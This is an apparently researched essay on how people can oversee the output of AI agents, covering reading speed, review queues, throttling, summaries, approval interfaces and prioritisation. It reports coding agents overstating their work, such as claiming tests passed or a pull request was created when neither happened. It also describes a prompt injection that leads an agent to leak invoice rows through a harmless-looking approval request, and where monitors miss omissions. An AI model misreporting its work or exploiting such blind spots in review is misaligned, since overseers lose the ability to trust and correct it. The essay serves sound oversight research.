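
Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the chosen speeds, and z is 1.64 to satisfy 95% of readers or 2.33 to satisfy 99%. A reader counts as satisfied if the text arrives at or above the speed they chose.

In the first study, 100 people read a bedtime story and an explanation of an economic concept. To satisfy 99% of readers, the story had to arrive at 21.2 words a second and the explanation at 12.0. Sending them at those speeds instead of GPT-4o's 45 words a second would save 63% of the computing power. Most of that saving doesn't depend on adjusting the speed to each text, since sending both at 21.2 words a second would save 53%.

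Xiao and Yang excluded 21 of the 100 people for failing attention checks. One check removed anyone who chose a faster speed for the economics text than for the story. Some of those people may have been careless, but removing them also makes the difference between the two texts look more consistent than it was.

In the second study, 200 people each read six of ten passages, which ranged from another bedtime story to an explanation of a philosophical concept. The language model's scores had a correlation of 0.955 with the median speed people chose for each passage, where 1 would be a perfect match. The Fog index had a correlation of 0.828. Both correlations are high, but they rest on only ten passages, and the difference in difficulty between philosophy and a story for six-year-olds is easy to detect.

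A service that sent all text at one speed would need to average 13.16 words a second to satisfy 95% of readers. If it used the language model's scores to vary the speed, it would need to average 10.95, which is 16.8% less. Xiao and Yang calculated the satisfaction rates from speeds people had chosen earlier. They did not have people read text at the speeds the method assigned and report whether they were satisfied.

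### Would slower text help a reviewer?

The method would barely slow the text down for a reviewer. Its average speed is 10.95 words a second, or 657 wpm, almost three times the ordinary reading rate of 238 wpm, because it must keep up with some of the fastest readers to satisfy 95% of people. Streaming at 238 wpm would irritate everyone who reads faster than average.

The studies also measured comfort. Xiao and Yang asked people to try to understand the text but did not test whether they understood it or could find a mistake in it. Readers can already go at their own pace as long as the text stays on the screen.

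*The effect of V.D.U. text-presentation rate on reading speed and comprehension* (1985), a Carleton University thesis, tested how well 90 psychology students understood text on a computer screen. The text appeared at roughly 150, 300, 1,200 or 9,600 words per minute (wpm), or a whole page at a time. Students understood most at 300 wpm and when the whole page appeared at once, and least at 150 and 9,600 wpm.

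Streaming at 9,600 wpm did harm but showing the page instantly did not, which is odd because both are far too fast to follow. A page that fills quickly may make people feel hurried, or the groups may have been too small to give stable results (about 18 students each, if they were equal in size). Either way, the best streaming speed had no clear advantage over showing the page instantly.

Display speed can change what people think of a text, though. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, showed 297 people AI-written passages at 160, 600 and 6,000 words per minute (wpm). Participants found 600 wpm the most comfortable and rated the text's quality highest at that speed.

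A much larger effect appeared on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. When a chatbot had already answered the same question, the site chose at random whether to show the stored answer, which appeared all at once, or generate a new one, which streamed. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found 265 answers that visitors had seen both ways. These answers won 57% of their decisive votes when they streamed and 29% when they appeared all at once. Visitors also called them superficial or incorrect more often when they appeared all at once.

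The random draw makes this good evidence that the way text appears affects how people judge it. But the study doesn't show which display leads to better judgements. Watching an answer unfold may make people overlook its errors, or a sudden block of text may make them too harsh. An organisation could test this on its reviewers by planting the same errors in both kinds of display and counting how many they catch in each.

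A delay before the text starts can have a similar effect. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people work with a chatbot that waited two, nine or 20 seconds before each answer. Those who waited two seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited nine. Many people took the longer delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, although the experimenters had held the answer back. A reviewer who makes the same assumption might trust a slow report more than it deserves. But Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Efendić and colleagues in which people relied less on an algorithm's predictions when it produced them slowly.

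Waiting may also discourage people from asking questions. On compar:IA, each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points. The visitors were not reviewers, but follow-up questions are one of the easier ways to check an AI's work, so designers should be reluctant to slow down the answers.

### Why queues get out of hand

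A cap on unreviewed work deals with the number of reports. One might be necessary even if the agents in the running example wrote 46 reports a day instead of 200. The reviewer can read 47 a day, but the reports don't arrive evenly. On a quiet morning the reviewer runs out of work and can't save the idle time for later. If five extra reports then arrive together, the backlog takes an average of five days to clear, because the reviewer can read only one more report a day than the agents write. With 40 reports a day, it would clear in less than one day.

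A standard queueing model gives the average time from a report's arrival to the end of its review:

time in days = 1 ÷ (reports the reviewer can read per day − reports that arrive per day)

| Reports arriving per day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to finished review | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 51% | 0.04 days (10 minutes) | 1 |
| 40 | 85% | 0.14 days (34 minutes) | 6 |
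| 45 | 96% | 0.5 days (2 hours) | 23 |
| 46 | 98% | 1 day (4 hours) | 46 |
| 47 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A day here means the reviewer's four working hours. Going from 40 to 46 reports is a 15% increase, but it makes the average time seven times as long.

The model assumes that reports arrive independently of one another and at a constant average rate during those four hours. One reviewer handles them in order and never speeds up or skips any. Review times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 5.1 minutes, so most reviews are short and a few are very long. The results are long-run averages, so a reviewer who started with no backlog on Monday would not see a full day's delay by Tuesday.

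The assumption about review times is too pessimistic for reports that are all 1,200 words long. If every review took exactly 5.1 minutes, the average time would be about 20 minutes at 40 reports a day and half a day at 46. Other assumptions are too optimistic. Agents that run overnight leave a pile of reports in the morning, and an agent that finishes a large project may deliver ten at once. Both make the queue longer than the formula predicts.

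At 200 reports a day, the backlog grows by 153 a day. After 20 working days it would contain 3,060 reports, and the reviewer would need another 65 days to read them even if the agents stopped.

### A cap on unreviewed work

With a cap of ten, the agents stop when ten reports are waiting or under review and resume when the reviewer finishes one. A new report has at most nine ahead of it, so the reviewer finishes it within about 51 minutes of working time, on average. The reviewer still reads only 47 reports a day, but nothing sits unread for weeks, and the agents can't build much on work that nobody has checked. Xiao and Yang mention a chat system called Andes that similarly pauses its stream of text when a user has too much left to read.

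A cap can also be too low. Seven agents that need 44 minutes per task finish at most 38 reports during the reviewer's four hours. If a cap of five had stopped the agents overnight, the reviewer would have at most 43 reports to read that day and would run out of work. A cap of 20 would leave enough for a full day, but a report might then wait in the queue for over an hour and a half.

The more serious risk is that a cap puts pressure on the reviewer, because clicking "approve" is the quickest way to restart idle agents. Twenty agents can write more than 100 reports in four hours, so a reviewer who skims at 471 wpm could clear about 94 a day, twice as many as before. A manager who looks only at the length of the queue would think the reviewer had improved. An organisation that uses a cap should therefore also plant faults to check that reviewers are still reading properly, and should not judge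 them by how busy they keep the agents.

### When should an agent wait?

A cap treats every report alike, but some steps matter much more than others. Reichel and colleagues propose deliberate pacing, which can pause an agent just before a consequential step. They argue that pauses should depend on how much of the reviewer's attention they take, how much they delay the project, and how much work somebody would have to redo if a mistake were found later.

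We can turn this into a rough rule. If the reviewer checks a decision before the agent builds on it, the time saved on average is:

chance that the decision is wrong × chance that the reviewer notices × time needed to redo the work later

Suppose a review of a database design takes half an hour, the reviewer notices 70% of bad designs, and replacing a bad one later would take 20 hours. Pausing for the review saves time if more than 3.6% of the designs are bad. But if an agent could replace the design later in one hour, pausing would save time only if more than 71% were bad. This calculation assumes that a bad design would eventually be discovered, and it counts an agent's hour as equal to a person's, which usually overstates the burden of having the agent redo the work. It also leaves out irreversible harm. An agent about to delete the only copy of the customer invoices should wait for review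 even if it is almost certainly right.

The best time to pause also depends on what people will check later. A developer who checks the requirements at the start can stop a misunderstanding from spreading into the design and the code. Reviewing the finished code may not reveal the misunderstanding, because code can meet the requirements and still be useless to the customer. But people who review every stage could spend much of their time on interruptions that change nothing.

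Reichel and colleagues have not tested any of this, and they don't say which decisions should trigger a pause or how long it should last. They plan to interview developers, record them at work and study logs of their agents' actions. To compare pauses across a whole project, they would rely mainly on data from existing projects and on simulations, because controlled experiments of that length would be very expensive.

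### Do people use the extra time?

Several experiments have tested much shorter delays. Most of them measured overreliance, which means following an AI's advice when it is wrong.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, identifying the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button to see the suggestion, or make their own choice first.

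When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion straight away followed it 64% of the time, compared with an average of 48% in the other three designs. Those three did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports making people think first but doesn't show how much the 30-second wait contributed.

The improvement was also incomplete. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 27% of the time in the designs with extra steps, compared with 49% for people with no AI. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the extra steps made no significant difference to accuracy. People also found the designs with extra steps more complex. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy thinking hard.

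Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, isolated the effect of speed by giving people the same kind of advice from slower and faster algorithms as they tried to recognise things in simple images. When the algorithm was slower, people followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about their own estimate and compare it with how the algorithm might have reached its answer. The result is encouraging because a wait that only made people more suspicious would have led them to reject good advice too.

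In these experiments, people waited before they saw the advice, but a reviewer often has the AI's answer from the start. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether extra time still helps in that case. In the study, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, with an AI's prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per question and could not move on early. For eight of the 36 questions, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction.

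People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had ten seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. On the other questions, they disagreed about 10% of the time however long they had. The extra time therefore seems to have helped them spot these planted errors without making them more sceptical in general. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the confidence interval for the trend puts the increase between ten and 25 seconds at 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

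A second experiment with 479 people was less encouraging. Rastogi and colleagues gave one group 25 seconds for predictions the AI was unsure about and 10 seconds for the rest. Another group had the same times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low. The table shows how often people were right when the AI was unsure and wrong.

| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 17.5 seconds for every question | 36.4% |
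| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% |
| 25 seconds when the AI was unsure | 37.5% |
| 25 seconds when the AI was unsure, with its confidence shown | 43.8% |
| 25 seconds and no AI | 61.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference. It may have helped when combined with the confidence label, but no group saw the label without the extra time, so any benefit could have come from the label alone. Across all questions, every group that used the AI scored between 61% and 62%, about the same as people without it.

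Hiding the AI's answer at first may help more than adding time. In the last row of the table, people who never saw the wrong prediction did far better than people who saw it and had just as long to think. That supports Mitchell and colleagues' advice that reviewers record their own view first, although there is often nothing to judge until the AI has written its report.

The timing of a pause may matter as well. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), people answered 30 questions, saw an AI's advice on each and could then change their answer. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they trusted it highly and 8% when they trusted it less. Forced pauses when trust was high reduced overreliance, but slowing people down when trust was low did not stop them from rejecting good advice. The researchers measured trust by asking people after every question. Their estimates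 from behaviour alone were too poor to use, so a working system would have to keep asking or pause for everyone.

Slowing people down hasn't worked in every test. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which none of three ways of making people think first reduced the AI's influence on their judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer over higher-stakes decisions but tended to follow wrong advice more often. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a short disclaimer that hardly slowed people down improved their use of AI advice more than changes that kept them on the page much longer. A reviewer who has to wait may not spend the time checking.

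The AI was also wrong more often in these experiments than in ordinary review. Buçinca and colleagues' simulated AI failed on a quarter of the questions, and the predictions in Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment were wrong 42% of the time. Somebody who approves an agent's requests all day may see one bad request in hundreds and have little reason to spend each pause looking for it. A 30-second wait before each of 100 daily requests would take 50 minutes, and the user would probably learn to do something else while waiting. Waiting only before the three most dangerous requests would take a minute and a half, and the user could at least tell from the pause that these requests were unusual.

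### Throttling the 200 reports

In the running example, throttling limits the agents to releasing 47 reports a day, the most the reviewer can read. The reviewer still catches 70% of the faults in them.

| | Reports released | Faults expected | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No throttling | 200 | 4 | 0.66 | 3.34 |
| Throttled to 47 | 47 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Missed faults fall by 92%, from more than three a day to about one every three and a half days. But the reviewer catches no more faults than before. The whole improvement comes from the 153 reports that the agents no longer release, 3.06 of which would have been faulty. This cuts output by just over 76%.

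The agents should start a report when the reviewer is ready for one, as they would under a cap. If they produced an average of 47 reports a day at random times, the queue would grow without limit.

Throttling also lets an organisation choose a more careful review, because the agents don't release reports unread while the reviewer is busy. If the reviewer spends 9.6 minutes on each report, including time to check its claims, the agents can release 25 a day, an eighth of their previous output. An average of 0.5 of those 25 would be faulty. If the extra checking raised the catch rate to 90%, which is only an assumption, the reviewer would miss 0.05 faulty reports a day, or one every 20 days.

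### Is it worth losing three quarters of the output?

An organisation that pays for agents to write 200 reports a day will object to getting 47. Some of the sources that Reichel and colleagues review argue similarly that a young software company in a fast-moving market may do better to release something adequate now and improve it later than to lose customers to a quicker competitor.

The usual reply is that mistakes take up time too, because somebody has to find each fault, repair it and redo whatever depended on it. Throttling loses about 150 sound reports a day and prevents about three missed faults, so it saves time overall if one missed fault wastes more time than 49 sound reports save. If a sound report saves a colleague 15 minutes, a missed fault would have to waste more than 12 hours of work.

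Many faults in software or accounting could easily do that much harm, and a wrong drug dose could do far more, but a poor restaurant recommendation in a travel itinerary would do less. The reply about rework is therefore strong for some reports and weak for others, and an organisation that slows all its agents equally will lose a lot of useful work that hardly needed checking.

The 76% loss of output may also matter less than it appears to. Reichel and colleagues cite programmers who argue that understanding, debugging and changing code takes them longer than writing it. If colleagues can only use 60 of the 200 reports a day, cutting the number to 47 loses at most 13 useful reports, as long as the agents write the most useful ones first. Throttling would then be worthwhile if a missed fault did more harm than losing a little over four useful reports, assuming somebody would have acted on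 the faults in the other 140.

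## Do summaries help?

Throttling keeps the reviewer's workload manageable by giving up most of the agents' output. Summarization shortens every report instead. In the four hours it takes to read 47 full reports, the reviewer could read 280-word summaries of all 200. But they can catch a fault in a report only if its summary preserves some sign of it.

Suppose a report recommends a supplier because its price is the lowest, but the price comes from a quote that is seven years old. The summary might read:

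> The agent recommends Supplier B, which has the lowest price at $4.10 a unit.

Or it might read:

> The agent recommends Supplier B, which has the lowest price at $4.10 a unit, according to a 2019 quote.

Both summaries are accurate. A reviewer could catch the fault from the second, but not from the first, however carefully they read it. The chance of catching a fault is therefore:

catch rate = chance that a sign of the fault survives × chance that the reviewer notices it

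If half of all faults leave a sign in the summary and the reviewer notices 70% of those signs, the catch rate is 35%.

### How accurate are AI summaries?

AI summaries often make a finding sound more general than it was. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts, checking for three changes. A summary might drop a quantity, for example by saying a drug "helps patients" when it helped 60% of participants. It might switch from past to present tense, which makes a result from one sample sound like a general fact. Or it might turn a finding into a recommendation.

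Summaries had twice the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the original abstracts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, while summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the instructions told it to avoid inaccuracies, that number rose to 80.

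A broad conclusion may still be true, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence supported each one. But the detail a summary omits may be what would have alerted a reviewer to a fault. If a report says that "three of the four customers who replied" liked a product and the summary says that "customers" liked it, a reviewer who reads only the summary can't see how weak the evidence is.

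Newer models' summaries still have weaknesses. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people rated summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models alongside human-written ones, without being told which was which. They ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. They found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, despite being shorter, but the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent. A reviewer who takes smooth writing as a sign of accuracy may therefore trust the GPT and Claude summaries too much.

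Some summaries add unsupported claims. Annotators for *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored AI summaries of clinical trials from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries averaged 2.73 for reporting statistics correctly, but only 1.55 for avoiding claims that the trial record didn't support. A reviewer who spot-checked only the numbers would have overestimated how faithful the summaries were.

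Other summaries leave things out. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) compared AI summaries of hospital stays with summaries by the patients' doctors. Of the 6,301 facts in the doctors' summaries that also appeared in the records, a general-purpose model left out 67% and a medical model 57%. Both models also included thousands of correct facts that the doctors had not. The models' summaries often differed from the doctors' in which facts they treated as important, but that doesn't necessarily make them wrong.

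Similar problems occur in AI scribes, which doctors already use to listen to consultations and write the clinical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of three such products in which 31% of 565 notes contained at least one verified failure. Two of the products recorded physical examinations that could not have happened because the consultations were by telephone. In three earlier audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

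Notes written by people are flawed too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. An organisation that replaced its AI summaries with human ones would pay much more for them and still lose some signs of faults.

### What agents report about their own work

A coding agent usually ends a job with a short report on what it did, and many developers read this instead of the full record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 real sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the agent's actions.

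Some omission is reasonable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. Low coverage is more of a concern because the amount left out gives reviewers little warning when something has gone wrong. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

Reports were also less reliable when the agent had departed from its plan. If it followed the plan, the order of events in the report tended to match the log. The further it departed, the more the report resembled the plan, so a developer who approved the plan and then read the report could easily miss the departure.

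Some claims had no matching action. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched through the test files, and another said it had created a pull request when the log showed no such step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't estimate how common this is, because the AI they used to check claims agreed poorly with a person and was too lenient towards the agents.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, had people check the claims. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more. Both studies drew on the same public collection of sessions, so they are not fully independent evidence.

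Yang and colleagues also examined a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged an agent's claim and the agent had admitted the problem. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. Another reported that a website was "deployed and healthy", although the health check had tested the previous version.

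These agents did real work and ran real checks, which made their reports convincing. They also seem to have missed their own mistakes. An agent can't report a fault it hasn't detected, so its report helps only if it happens to include a revealing detail, such as where it uploaded the code. Faulty work may therefore be especially likely to come with a summary that looks fine. The model's visible reasoning may not reveal the fault either, because it can leave out part of what drove the answer.

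### Can people find errors from a shorter account?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who reviewed the work of a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of 12 attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. The display listed the agent's steps in detail with summaries in between, but only three of the six participants who reviewed those attempts noticed the estimate.

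The second study tried three shorter displays:

- a flowchart of the agent's steps
- a short written account with links to screenshots
- a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed

When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked account and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The checklist also took the longest. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the aquarium task, for instance, visiting the website, finding the prices and adding them up is a reasonable process, and a flowchart of it would look the same if one of the prices were a guess.

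In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the ordinary display with a version that added the checklist and links to the full record. People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new version and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new version and 73% with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting more correct answers.

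People who missed an error were also more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The checklist may have falsely reassured them. The researchers based it on the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met.

People in the second and third studies could still read the full record, so these studies tested summaries as a guide to the record. Catch rates would probably have been lower if people had seen only the summaries. The groups were also too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

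Reviewers may not be able to tell when they have seen too little. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent on several tasks. They detected far more defects in some tasks than in others, but their confidence barely changed. Many ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. A manager who asks reviewers whether the summaries are good enough may therefore get a misleading answer.

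### The same facts in two arrangements

Requests for approval are also summaries, usually of a single step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 21 agent systems in use and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. An action can look harmless in such a request if the reviewer doesn't know what came before, a weakness that Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

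In their main example, a user asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the invoice rows.

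Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each decided whether to approve 12 such requests, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each participant used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The second interface added the exact details, such as the file and recipient.
- The log also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in order of time.
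- The ledger contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the result. It quoted the user's restriction, highlighted the relevant events and stated their combined effect just above the buttons.

For the invoices, the ledger recorded that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. It did not indicate whether this broke the rules. Participants could check the statement by opening the events behind it.

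| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55%) | 10 of 120 (8%) | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43%) | 12 of 120 (10%) | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Log | 39 of 120 (33%) | 15 of 120 (13%) | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24%) | 17 of 120 (14%) | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

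Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. They approved 27 fewer unsafe requests with the log than with the conventional prompt, but took more than twice as long and found the work much more demanding. They also refused slightly more legitimate requests.

Comparing the log with the ledger isolates the effect of arrangement. People using the ledger approved ten fewer unsafe requests, answered more comprehension questions correctly (82% compared with 77%) and decided about five seconds faster, with about the same workload. But the difference in unsafe approvals is uncertain. After adjusting for scenarios and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

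The ledger did not help people catch violations that depended on a chain of steps. They approved seven of 30 such requests with each interface. A single sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through several versions.

Real requests would also be unsafe much less often than those in the study. Suppose one in 100 is unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. With the conventional prompt, a reviewer who handled 1,000 requests would approve five or six of the ten unsafe ones, wrongly refuse about 83 legitimate ones and spend 4.5 hours. With the ledger, they would approve two or three unsafe requests, wrongly refuse about 140 legitimate ones and spend 9.2 hours. The ledger would be worth the extra time and wrong refusals for bank transfers, but perhaps not for edits to a draft. People tend to miss more when targets are rare, so reviewers would probably approve more unsafe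 requests with either interface than this estimate suggests.

The participants saw only correct statements. In practice, a monitoring program has to work out the combined effect from its own record of what the agent did. In a separate test, the program detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge six. If those seven went ahead unseen and a reviewer used the ledger for the rest, about 29% of violations would get through. With the log, 33% got through, so the program's misses would cancel about half of the ledger's advantage.

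### Keeping the detail within reach

The ledger's links let a reviewer check a summary without reading the whole record. Similarly, a layered display shows only the short version until the reviewer opens the rest.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials of such a display at Meta. When a reviewer commented on code, an AI tool wrote a possible fix. At first, reviewers saw these fixes in full and spent 5.5% longer looking at the code, because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The team then collapsed the fixes so that reviewers saw them only if they chose to, and the extra time disappeared.

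In that case the code's author still saw the fix and decided whether to use it. Hiding text is riskier if nobody else will read it, since reviewers may rarely open the hidden part. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people turned to the full record only eight times in about 35 reviews with the checklist, and twice with the linked account. A designer could use the top layer for the details most likely to reveal a fault, such as dates, sources and failed tests.

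Highlighting changes works when the reviewer has already checked an earlier version. If an agent updates a 1,200-word report every week and changes 100 words, reading only the changes takes 25 seconds instead of five minutes. Three participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to see changes to the agent's plan this way. But a change can make an untouched sentence wrong. If the agent updates a sales figure on the first page and leaves the old conclusion on the last, a reviewer who sees only the highlighted figure will miss the contradiction. Highlighting changes also doesn't help with the 200 reports in the running example, because they are all new.

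### Asking another model

Having a different model write or check the summary might help reveal faults the agent didn't detect, because the second model can read the record without having made the same mistake. But Liu and colleagues found that different models wrote summaries in a similar style, so two models may also leave out similar details.

Researchers have long used AI to help people judge text that is too long to read. In 2021, OpenAI trained a model to summarise books by summarising short passages, then summarising groups of those summaries until only one was left. A person could check any step without reading the whole book. But the losses from each round compound. If each round preserves 80% of the signs of a problem, only 51% remain after three.

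In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had models write critiques to help people evaluate summaries. A critique can point directly to a problem, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on a summary happening to include the detail that reveals it. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes planted in research papers. Researchers also examined 316 problems it had reported in other papers and found that 83% were genuine.

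Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Using several systems therefore catches many more errors, but their false alarms would also add up, and Litvak did not count those. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions.

Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in clinical notes. They gave AI checkers the transcript of a consultation and two versions of the note, one with a planted error. The checkers scored the flawed version lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was a false statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would achieve 50%. Omissions are harder to catch because the note contains no false statement to compare with the transcript.

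Detection improved when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method was useful but still missed most omissions, detecting 37% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagging 6% of the complete ones.

A second model is better at checking the claims in a summary than at noticing what the summary leaves out. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra coding agents' reports together with the records of their work. When they asked it only to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. When they asked it to check for the kinds of error they had seen before, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. An organisation could run such a check before the reviewer sees the summary. It would catch an agent that claims to have run tests it never ran, but not one that accurately reports the $4.10 price and omits the date.

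Giving the second model more to read doesn't always help. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers that saw a detailed account of another model's work missed almost no errors but wrongly rejected 60% of correct work, up from 39% without the account. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it referred to reduced false alarms by up to 32 percentage points. If the overseer is meant to save a person time, frequent false alarms could defeat that purpose.

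### 200 summaries in four hours

In the running example, 200 summaries of 280 words come to 56,000 words, which take 3.9 hours to read at 238 words per minute. If half of the four faults leave a sign and the reviewer notices 70% of those, they catch:

4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.4 faults a day

That is more than twice the 0.66 they would catch by reading 47 full reports at random. The result depends heavily on the assumption that half of the faults leave a sign.

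| Faults that leave a sign | Caught per day | Missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 | 3.72 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 3.30 |
| 50% | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| 75% | 2.10 | 1.90 |
| 100% | 2.80 | 1.20 |

A reviewer catches more faults by reading summaries than by reading full reports if more than about 24% of faults leave a sign in the summary. This threshold is almost the same as the share of the text that the summaries keep, which is 23% (280 of 1,200 words). If a summary kept details at random, about 23% of the signs would survive, and the reviewer would do no better than before because they would be reading a quarter of every report instead of a quarter of the reports in full. Summaries help only if the model that writes them is better than chance at keeping the details that reveal faults.

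None of the studies measured the share of faults that leave a sign in the summary. The hospital summaries kept 33% to 43% of the facts that doctors thought worth including, which would correspond to 0.9 to 1.2 faults a day. But doctors had picked those facts as important, whereas the sign of a fault may be a minor detail, such as the date of a quote. A model that leaves out odd details could do worse than chance. An organisation could measure the share by planting faults in full reports, having the model summarise them, and counting how many summaries still contain a sign.

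Summaries are dense, which adds to cognitive load, so the reviewer may also read more slowly or notice less. At 200 wpm, the reviewer would finish 171 summaries and catch 1.2 faults. If they read all 200 summaries but noticed only a third of the signs, they would be back to catching about 0.66 faults.

The schedule also leaves less than five minutes, not quite enough to read one full report, so the reviewer would have to reject reports on suspicion alone. If they wrongly flagged 7% of the sound ones, like the strict reviewer in the earlier example, someone else would have to deal with about 14 false alarms a day.

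The reviewer would need about 76 minutes to read every flagged report in full. The summaries would then have to be cut from 280 words to about 195, and shorter summaries are likely to leave out more signs of faults.

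## Does sending people only the most important items help?

A reviewer who reads 200 summaries sees a little of every report. With prioritization, the same reviewer reads 47 reports in full, and another AI system chooses which ones. Those 47 could include all four of the day's faulty reports or none, depending on how well the system tells faulty reports from sound ones.

### Ranking, thresholds and random samples

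The system usually scores each report by how risky it looks. With a ranking, the reviewer starts at the highest score and works down until the four hours are up. With a threshold, the reviewer gets every report that scores above a fixed limit, however many there are.

If 20 reports pass the threshold one day and 90 the next, the reviewer has too little to do on the first day and too much on the second. Reading reports in ranked order for four hours each day keeps the workload constant, but leaves 43 risky-looking reports unread on the second day.

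Choosing reports at random, regardless of their scores, is a slow way to find rare faults, but it gives reviewers a representative sample of all the reports, including those the system wrongly scores as safe.

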